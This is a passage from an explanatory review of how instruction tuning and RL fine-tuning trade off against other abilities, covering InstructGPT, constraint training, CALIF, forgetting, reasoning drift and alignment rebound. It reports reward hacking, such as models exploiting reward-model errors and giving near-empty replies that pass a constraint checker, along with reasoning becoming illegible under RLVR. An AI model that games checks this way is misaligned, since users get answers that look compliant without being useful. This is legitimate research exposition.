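| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The SQuADv2 score fell by 17.8 points, but some other abilities improved. The score on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, rose from 61.4 for GPT-3 to 71.1 after RLHF.

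The last column shows the remedy. During RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict ordinary text from its pretraining data, with a coefficient $\gamma$ that set the weight of this extra task:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{pretraining}}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

In experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered the losses on DROP and SQuADv2. The reward model's score fell as $\gamma$ rose, but human ratings barely changed. Ouyang and colleagues chose a $\gamma$ of 27.8 for all model sizes. The remedy roughly doubled the training time, so reducing the loss of abilities raised the developer's computing costs.

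Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL penalty instead of mixing in pretraining text. With $\beta$ at 2.0, a hundred times the default, the model still did not recover its scores on the two tests, and its reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the model with its reference only on the prompts used in RLHF, which came from OpenAI's customers. A model can stay close to its reference on these prompts and still get worse at reading comprehension, whereas training on pretraining text directly exercises a much wider range of abilities.

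A small penalty did improve the replies. With the pretraining text included, Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, and asked people to rate the replies from 1 to 7. Values of 0.01 to 0.02 did best, while 0 and 2 both did badly. With no penalty, the model can probably learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. With a very strong one, it can hardly learn from the reward. A developer who removes every restraint therefore gets worse replies, rather than the most helpful model with some other ability weakened.

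The best value of $\beta$ differs between projects because it depends on the length of the run and the scale of the reward. Some later methods adjust $\beta$ during training.

The InstructGPT results partly support this view. Instruction training clearly lowered scores on other tasks. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the loss but left a gap on DROP and translation, and longer training brought some of the loss back. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the number of training episodes for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. But raters liked the replies about as much after pretraining text was added, so most of the loss was not a necessary result of following instructions.

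### Training directly on constraints

InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in general, while Pyatkin and colleagues trained specifically for constraints that a program can check. This makes the training pressure stronger and easier to measure. They started from Tülu-3-8B-DPO, a version of the open Tülu 3 model already trained with SFT and DPO. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with one or more constraints, taken from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones. None of the templates came from IFBench.

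The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several replies to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward increased with each constraint a reply met and did not depend on whether the reply answered the request.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO, the starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
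| After training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| With an added preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – | – | – |

The rise on IFEval could partly reflect practice on its templates. The rise of 19.1 points on IFBench is better evidence of a general skill, because the model had never trained on those constraints. It improved most on IFBench's constraints on word choice, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, where its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

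Training for closer instruction following mainly harmed the quality of whole replies. The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell by more than a third, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other abilities as slight. Its scores changed much less on school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests from users, so the damage extended beyond prompts with checkable constraints.

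Quality also fell on the constrained prompts. GPT-4.1, again rating replies without being shown the constraints, scored the original model higher than the trained one on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. One training prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with added requirements for at least 972 words, several highlighted sections and a few unrelated keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did no calculation.

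A second experiment also rewarded the quality of replies. If a reply met some of its constraints, a reward model scored it as a whole. A score above 7 added 1 to the reward, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. After 1,100 steps, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval.

Taken together, the runs suggest that further gains in instruction following bring larger losses elsewhere. The first 5.0 points gained on IFEval came with a loss of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval, and the next 6.1 came with a further loss of 10.3. The penalised objective shows a similar pattern, with each further gain in compliance requiring more distance. But the two runs used different rewards and may have differed in length, so they don't trace a single curve. The preference reward may have reduced the loss that comes with a given gain, and others have since tried to repair the loss with a likelihood-based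 method.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on constraints straight after pretraining. It scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K. The model had never had ordinary instruction training and so had little conversational skill to lose, which means these low scores don't necessarily show a large loss of ability.

There can also be a trade-off between forms of instruction following. The usual test has a single turn, while the rewriting version described earlier has several. After training on single-turn data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version with ordinary instruction training, scored 89.1 on single-turn IFEval constraints and 85.2 on multi-turn ones. After training on multi-turn data, it scored 81.5 and 90.2. Training on a mixture removed most of the trade-off, with scores of 86.6 and 89.5. On IFBench, the mixture did better than either type of data alone.

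Following instructions can make models worse at a task even without further training. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that adding constraints to the prompt made models significantly worse at solving tasks, even when the constraints were self-evident. This supports the idea that attending to an instruction makes the rest of the answer worse. However, the paper also suggests that reinforcement learning may improve task performance and robustness to constraints together, which would be hard to explain if the two always competed.

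### Undoing part of the instruction tuning

Most experiments compare a model before and after training, and reveal little about what lies in between. Partial adaptation gives a view of the middle without any new training. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, subtracted the weights of a pretrained model, $W_B$, from those of its instruction-tuned version, $W_I$. They then added back only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

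$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the pretrained model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fully tuned one. Fleshman and Van Durme reasoned that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so applying its full effect might overfit the model to the new data. In their question-answering experiments, which combined instruction tuning with new knowledge from news articles, applying half of each change gave robust results.

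İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this on 18 open models in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, varying $\lambda$ in steps of one eighth. They used 21 datasets to test in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of financial news and finding an answer in a passage. They tested instruction following with AlpacaEval.

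All 18 models did best on in-context learning with $\lambda$ below 1, most often around one half. In 17 cases, the best mixture beat both the pretrained and the fully tuned model. Llama-3 8B, for example, scored 59.4 before tuning and 58.3 after it, but 61.9 at $\lambda = 4/8$. Only Mixtral 8x22B did best with no instruction tuning.

The improvement in in-context learning came with weaker instruction following. At the setting that was best for in-context learning, each of the 17 models with a measured result had a lower AlpacaEval win rate than its fully tuned version. The median drop was 6.5 percentage points, with a range from 0.9 for Llama-3.3 70B to 16.6 for Llama-2 70B.

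Moving larger models less far back from full tuning could avoid most of this loss. İrsoy and colleagues looked for settings that reduced the AlpacaEval win rate by no more than 1% of its value. The third column below gives the in-context scores at these settings, calculated from the percentage gains they report.

| Model | In-context score, fully tuned | Score at almost no cost to AlpacaEval | Best score at any λ | AlpacaEval change at the best score |
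|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 60.9 | 64.5 (λ = 5/8) | 65.9 (λ = 2/8) | −16.6 points |
| Llama-3 70B | 66.6 | 69.9 (λ = 5/8) | 70.4 (λ = 3/8) | −6.0 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 70.0 | 71.2 (λ = 6/8) | 71.4 (λ = 5/8) | −0.9 points |

Llama-2 70B gained 3.6 of a possible 5.0 points with almost no loss on AlpacaEval, and nearly all of the 16.6-point loss came with the remaining 1.4 points.

The immediate reason is that the larger models' AlpacaEval scores level off well before $\lambda$ reaches 1, so reducing $\lambda$ slightly from full tuning barely changes them. In-context scores peak at a much lower $\lambda$ and are already falling over that range, so the same reduction raises them. İrsoy and colleagues leave the deeper cause to future work.

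One possible cause is that larger models need less change to give the desired replies. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to each next token before and after instruction tuning, and found that they shifted less in larger models. If a pretrained model is already close to giving the desired replies, part of the weight change may be enough to make those replies the most likely ones, and the rest may only raise their probability further.

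Suppose two models both give a good conversational reply 98% of the time after full tuning, which corresponds to log-odds of 4 (the logarithm of the chance of a good reply divided by the chance of a bad one). Suppose also that the log-odds rise linearly with $\lambda$, starting from −4 in the first model and −1 in the second. At $\lambda = 5/8$, the first gives a good reply 73% of the time and the second 89%, so the model that started closer loses less when a developer undoes part of the tuning. This is only an illustration, since a model's output need not change in proportion to its weights.

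The results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between instruction following and other abilities. In half of the 18 models, instruction tuning improved both instruction following and in-context learning compared with the pretrained version. The two abilities probably rise together in the lower part of the tuning range and conflict only after in-context learning has peaked. In the larger models, the last part of the tuning lowers in-context learning and adds almost nothing to instruction following. A developer who steps back from that last part can recover some in-context learning with little loss of instruction following, but each further gain requires giving up more.

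It is less clear what the tuned models lost. İrsoy and colleagues point out that instruction tuning encourages long, conversational replies, while many of their tests require a short, exact answer. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of knowledge. The intermediate models are also averages of the two endpoint models' weights, so they may differ from the models a developer would get by stopping instruction tuning early.

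## The view that the data and the reward cause the damage

In the previous section's invented example, a good compliant answer and an empty one earned the same reward, but a different reward could have favoured the good one. Some researchers think most of the damage from fine-tuning occurs because developers reward too little of what they want or train on replies too unlike the model's own. If they are right, better rewards and data should make a model more responsive and reduce drift across training.

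### What a constraint checker leaves out

Yoon and colleagues looked for the problem in released frontier models by giving them requests from IFBench with and without the added constraint. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each reply answered the request, from 1 to 10. All the models answered well without the constraint. Adding it lowered the ratings, which fell most for the models that met the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for an explanation when the request had no constraint. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the checker and scored 2.

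Frontier models differ in many ways, so this pattern alone can't establish the cause. The open OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints than the DPO checkpoint before it but gave worse answers. However, that RLVR stage mixed constraint prompts with other tasks, which may have contributed.

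Bayes' rule gives a precise account of what the checker omits. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a reply $y$,

the rule can be written in logarithms as

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply, so the best reply is the one with the largest sum of the first two. The first term depends on whether the reply meets the constraints, which a program can check. The second is the reply's probability given the request alone. The one-word reply "config" has the highest possible first term but a very low second term, since hardly anyone would answer a plain request to explain some code that way. A reward based only on the checker measures only the first term. In the OLMo 3 pairs, the second term fell during RLVR.

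The usual KL penalty doesn't fill this gap, because it compares the trained model with the reference model on the full prompt, including the constraints. If the reference model often responds to a difficult constraint with an empty reply, the penalty does little to discourage such replies.

### How CALIF changes the reward

The missing term suggests a simple repair: also reward replies that the reference model considers likely given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues measure this with the average log-probability per token,

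$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. When they added a bonus that grew with $\ell$, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive replies. A repeated phrase is easy to predict, so it raises the average without improving the answer.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The values of $\ell$ for these two replies, written $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the lower and upper limits. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new reply meets and $b$ is a fixed bonus, the reward is

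$$R(y) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ v + b & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reply below the lower limit fits the request less well than what the model wrote under the same constraints before training, so it gets the checker's reward but no bonus. A reply above the upper limit is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which may be a sign of repetition, so it gets no reward. When $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$, there is no middle range, and the reward is $v$ up to $\ell_1$ and zero above it.

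In the main experiments $b$ was 0.1. The training prompts had at most five constraints, so meeting one more always added at least 0.2, and the bonus could never make up for a missed constraint. On a prompt with two constraints, an empty reply below the lower limit earns 1.0 if it meets both, while a full answer within the range earns 0.6 if it meets only one and 1.1 if it meets both. The bonus thus mostly favours the better of two equally compliant replies. CALIF needs no judge model, because RLVR with a KL penalty already keeps the reference model in memory.

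### What CALIF gains and what it gives up

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The table gives IFBench averages over these five settings.

| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Checker-only training lowered quality in every setting, while CALIF kept average quality at about its starting level. But CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.66 points, less than half of the 17.95 points gained with the checker alone. CALIF reduced the trade-off between quality and constraint satisfaction, though these results don't show that a better reward can remove it.

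Some of the improvement lost with CALIF was worth little. On prompts where a model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the checker alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. The score of 44.93 counts a reply like "config" as a full success. Neither average shows how many replies both pass the checker and answer the request well, which is the count needed to measure how much useful compliance CALIF loses.

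Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B, without step-by-step reasoning, show what each part of the reward does.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
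| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the checker alone, the model moved towards short replies that hardly fit the request. The direct bonus pushed it towards repetition instead, and the answers got even worse. CALIF needs both limits to avoid these failures.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to protect quality with a stronger KL penalty. Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.05 restored the checker-only model's quality to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF, which changes the reward, gained about eight times as much at nearly the same quality. This is good evidence that the trade-off between instruction following and quality is not fixed.

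CALIF also helped with instructions that no program had checked in training. On three benchmarks in which replies must meet written criteria, it improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14. Checker-only training beat CALIF only on a measure of format, in four of the five settings. That measure was the closest to the constraints used in training.

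All of these tests measure how well a model follows and answers instructions, so they don't show whether CALIF protects unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, from changes to the shared weights.

### Training on the model's own replies

Other evidence for this view comes from comparing types of training data. SFT usually uses replies from other sources, whereas RL uses on-policy data, replies sampled from the model as it trains. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared how much the two methods make a model forget.

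They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following the constraints in IFEval, answering the general-knowledge questions in MMLU, or Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics problems and on two safety datasets. SFT used correct replies from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. RL used either GRPO or REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't adjust each reply's reward by comparing it with the rewards of other replies.

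In the table, the first number is the improvement on the trained task, and the second is the average loss on the other tests, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
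| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO caused far less forgetting than SFT in every row. On IFEval, however, SFT learned more, so the two methods were at different points on the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

GRPO differs from SFT in its data, its KL penalty and the way it weights replies, and Chen and colleagues tested these differences separately. Removing the penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's weighting, usually learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues concluded that the on-policy data explain most of GRPO's advantage over SFT. This conclusion is weaker for instruction following than for the other two tasks, because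 the exception to the KL result occurred on IFEval, the instruction-following task, and models trained with REINFORCE also forgot the most on that task.

Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving SFT on-policy data. They had Qwen models generate new replies at the start of each pass through the prompts, kept the correct ones, and trained on those. This version matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. Generating the replies only once, from the original model, did not prevent forgetting. The smaller Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers. To reduce forgetting, the data apparently have to be regenerated as the model changes.

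RL on IFEval also left conversational quality almost intact. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 41.6% to 43.1% after RL, but fell to 23.5% after SFT. In Pyatkin and colleagues' work, by contrast, RL on constraints cut a model's AlpacaEval score by more than a third. One possible reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues trained less intensively. They used about 13,000 prompts twice, with $\beta$ at 0.05, while Yoon and colleagues, who saw large losses of quality, used 95,373 prompts up to four times, with $\beta$ at 0.001. On-policy data do not protect against a poor reward, since the model that learned to answer "config" had also trained on its own replies.

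### Why the model's own replies may help

RL causes less forgetting than SFT, which is surprising given the KL divergence each minimises. RL minimises a reverse KL, which penalises a model only lightly when it stops giving some replies, so one might expect RL to cause more forgetting than SFT, which minimises a forward KL.

Chen and colleagues explain the opposite result with a toy model in which every possible reply is a point on a line, and a policy is a curve showing how probable each point is. The ideal policy has two peaks. The larger one, with three quarters of the probability, represents what the language model already knows, and the smaller one represents the new task. The language model's starting policy also has two peaks, one close to the peak for existing knowledge and the other some distance from the peak for the new task.

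SFT draws its examples only from the hill of probability for the new task. Training on each example raises the probability there, partly by taking it from the old hill. RL draws examples from both of the model's own hills. Those from the old hill already fit the ideal policy, so they change the model little, while the others gradually move the second hill towards the new task. In the simulation, the SFT model had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old hill by the time it learned the new task, while RL left that hill largely intact.

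The result reverses if the model starts with only one hill. It has to move that hill to reach the new task, and RL loses slightly more of the old overlap (0.70) than SFT does (0.64). RL also begins to forget in the two-hill version when the second hill starts too far from the new task. The advantage of on-policy data therefore seems to depend on the model already having some behaviour close to what the new task requires. A line with two hills is far simpler than a language model, and Chen and colleagues present it as intuition rather than proof.

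### Smaller steps and replayed text

Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from training too aggressively. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations based on patient notes. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval and tests of school mathematics and programming.

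| Learning rate | MedCalc accuracy | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.4 | 69.2 |

Compared with the larger learning rate, the smaller one lowered accuracy on the new task by 2.4 points and left general ability 31.1 points higher. Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from training at the larger rate or an even higher one.

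They also derived an upper bound on the general loss. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new data and a step size $s$, the loss is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 s$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The formula therefore can't guarantee that learning will be free of side effects, however small the steps. In the experiments, too, a smaller learning rate didn't remove every loss.

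The constants depend mainly on "hard" tokens, those to which the model gives a low probability. For each token in the data, SFT raises the score from which the model computes that token's probability $p$, by an amount proportional to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95, and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. A model that writes its own training replies would choose the second token only about once in a hundred times. Replies from elsewhere may contain it often, which may partly explain why such data cause more forgetting.

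Two of Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a product-classification task, models tolerated the higher learning rate when the target reply was only a label, which has few hard tokens, but not when it also included written reasoning. On MedCalc, at the higher rate, giving hard tokens less weight raised general ability from 38.1 to 50.2, while task accuracy fell only from 55.8 to 54.2.

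When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT on a model's own initial replies, the model forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy, even with more passes through the data.

Another way to change the training data is replay, which mixes in text that resembles what the model learned from earlier. InstructGPT's developers could use their own pretraining data, but most open models are released without theirs. Riemer and colleagues used a public collection of web text instead and tested the mixture on Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on 1,000 examples of one of five tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

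| Training | Loss on six general tests | Improvement on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One replay example per task example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay alone removed about two thirds of the forgetting, with almost no reduction in learning on the new task. Adding a weak KL penalty removed over 80% of the forgetting, and the models learned the task at least as well as before. The stronger penalty (last row) eliminated the remaining forgetting but reduced learning by 40%. Using one replay example for each task example also doubles the computation.

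The improvements on the new task are small partly because of how Riemer and colleagues measured them. They used BERTScore, which compares a reply's meaning with that of a reference answer, and the models already scored about 81 before training. A difference of a few tenths in this score might reflect a noticeable difference in quality.

Forgetting was greater in larger models in these experiments. Ordinary SFT lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 9.3 points and the largest model's by 20.9, which left the largest model slightly below the smallest one's original score.

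### When the reward ignores the reasoning

RL causes less forgetting than SFT in these comparisons, but it can still degrade behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. RLVR often rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning can become hard to read without any loss of reward. OpenAI's GPT-5 has produced illegible reasoning of this kind.

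They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, with human language first, averaged over prompts. Suppose that people solving a problem write a clear line of reasoning 99% of the time and a garbled one 1% of the time, and that a model answers correctly with either. If the model uses the clear version one time in 100, its drift is 4.5 nats. At one time in 10,000, the drift is 9.1 nats, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, while the reward stays the same.

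Sullivan and Koller prove the general result that a sequence of models can drift without limit while its expected reward never falls. SFT on complete solutions limits this drift because the training data include the clear reasoning. The training loss grows without bound as the probability of that reasoning approaches zero, and they assume that SFT never increases this loss.

These theorems concern what the training objective permits, under several assumptions:

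- Any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls counts as an RLVR run, even if no real algorithm would produce it.
- The reward depends only on the final answer, and there is no KL penalty.
- Human language, the SFT data and the starting model all give every possible text some probability, however small.

The limit for SFT is finite but could be very large, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular SFT run could drift more than a particular RLVR run.

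Adding a KL penalty would change the first result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the ideal policy implies that training can reduce a reply's probability by a factor of at most $\exp(1/\beta)$. Language drift at the ideal policy can then exceed the reference model's by at most $1/\beta$ nats. This bound is 20 nats at $\beta = 0.05$ but 1,000 at $\beta = 0.001$, so a weak penalty barely limits drift.

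The theorems are compatible with the finding that RL forgets less. Chen and colleagues measured how RL changed test scores in actual runs, whereas the theorems give an upper limit on how much reasoning text could change. A model can keep all its scores while its reasoning becomes harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller also expect RLVR to stay close to the starting model when that model can already solve the task. They predict language drift mainly on tasks that require new behaviour. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' toy model, RL forgets when the new task is far away.

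To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems with both methods. They then showed three other models parts of each trained model's reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer that the reasoning was leading to. They took less accurate guesses to mean that the reasoning was less legible.

Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems before training, and their reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after SFT. This remained true when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and its reasoning was about equally legible after either method. The results fit the prediction, but they come from one dataset and three models, which differ in more than their initial skill. SFT also trained the models on clearly written solutions, so some of its advantage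 in legibility is to be expected.

A third theorem holds that any cap on language drift also caps the expected reward, which suggests that even a better reward could not prevent the drift without limiting the expected reward. The best policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct, while human language gives every other answer some probability, so the divergence between them is infinite.

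This proof doesn't require the reasoning to become unreadable, since a model that reasoned in plain English and never made a mistake would also have infinite drift by this definition. A cap on drift could also reduce accuracy very little. If people answer a question wrongly 5% of the time and a model does so once in a million times, the difference in answers alone contributes only 0.49 nats of drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that pairing the same reasoning with different answers changes what the reasoning means.

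They have not yet tested this theorem experimentally. They do cite DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero, a model whose reasoning switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the switches made the reasoning easier to read but lowered the model's performance.

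## The view that pretraining pulls fine-tuned behaviour back

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, and some researchers think this imbalance makes fine-tuned behaviour fragile. In their view, training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests only slightly changes the behaviour it learned from trillions of tokens, so almost any later training can undo the change. This would explain why a model may stop following instructions when a developer trains it on something else.

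### Training as data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalise the view in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They start from a known link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a suitable code can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict a text better therefore amounts to training it to store the text in fewer bits, so the compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) can be used in place of the training loss.

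They then treat the model as a single code for several datasets. They represent each dataset as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token with its probability. A model of limited size can store the tree only to a certain depth. In the combined tree, each branch's probability is an average weighted by dataset size, so the code fits the largest dataset best.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, which teach the model to behave as its developers want, and $D_3$ a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues derive how the compression of the first two datasets changes as $D_3$ grows. Up to a constant factor,

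$$\frac{\text{change for } D_2}{\text{change for } D_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

A model trained on ten trillion tokens of pretraining data and one billion of alignment data has seen 10,000 times as much pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, but the softer one stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the alignment data is the softer spring. They call this property elasticity.

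The theorem assumes that the probabilities in all three trees follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. The direction of the change is less certain than its relative size. The theorem describes changes in a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise in this quantity means better compression by definition, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as a loss.

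### Resistance and rebound

The theory predicts resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, so training it away from that behaviour is harder than training it back. Rebound means that the further fine-tuning has moved a model, the faster it returns when later trained in the opposite direction.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. They had each snapshot answer the same new prompts, then trained earlier snapshots on the replies of later ones, and later snapshots on the replies of earlier ones. Training loss was lower when later snapshots were trained on earlier replies in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. The two directions had different target replies, however, so the loss may have been lower partly because the earlier snapshots' replies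 were easier to predict.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of negative reviews. A second version used safe and unsafe replies. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, fell faster and ended lower. After the steep fall, the decline levelled off. They take this as the point where the models had come close to their pretrained behaviour and resistance took over. The pattern also appeared on the film reviews when they trained on negative reviews first, and when they used DPO for the second stage.

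A faster fall alone would not require a pull from pretraining. SFT makes the strongest corrections on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, so training on negative reviews strongly corrects a model that almost never writes them. The lower final score is harder to explain this way. If a model's current score alone determined how fast it changed, the model that started higher would first fall to the other's starting level and then follow the same path with a delay, so it could never end up below the other. Something other than the score must therefore differ between the models.

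Rebound also grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. This agrees with Riemer and colleagues' finding that larger models forgot more. Ji and colleagues also saw rebound in a 72-billion-parameter model.

The experiment closest to the theory used TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released copies from different points in its pretraining. Copies that had seen more text rebounded more strongly. Since the architecture stayed the same, this supports a role for the amount of pretraining, but a model with more pretraining may also learn faster from any new examples. Ji and colleagues did not follow elasticity through the whole course of pretraining and alignment because of the cost. They also left open how much training data elasticity needs to appear.

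If rebound applies to instruction following, training a model more heavily to follow instructions may make it lose that behaviour faster. However, the rebound experiments covered tone and safety, and results for instruction following are mixed. The Laguna models lost some of their instruction following during later reinforcement learning, but a Qwen model in Thede and colleagues' tests kept it after training on legal data.

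### A rebound force in the training gradient

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how fast later SFT changes a behaviour. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a reply of the desired kind, such as a safe one. In the simplest case, every reply is a single token, and training on one token does not directly change the scores of others. One small training step then changes $S$ by approximately

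$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2 - S\sum_i a_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the share of token $i$ in the training data. The $a_i$ are the model's probabilities for each token when its reply is of the desired kind, and the $b_i$ are those when it is not.

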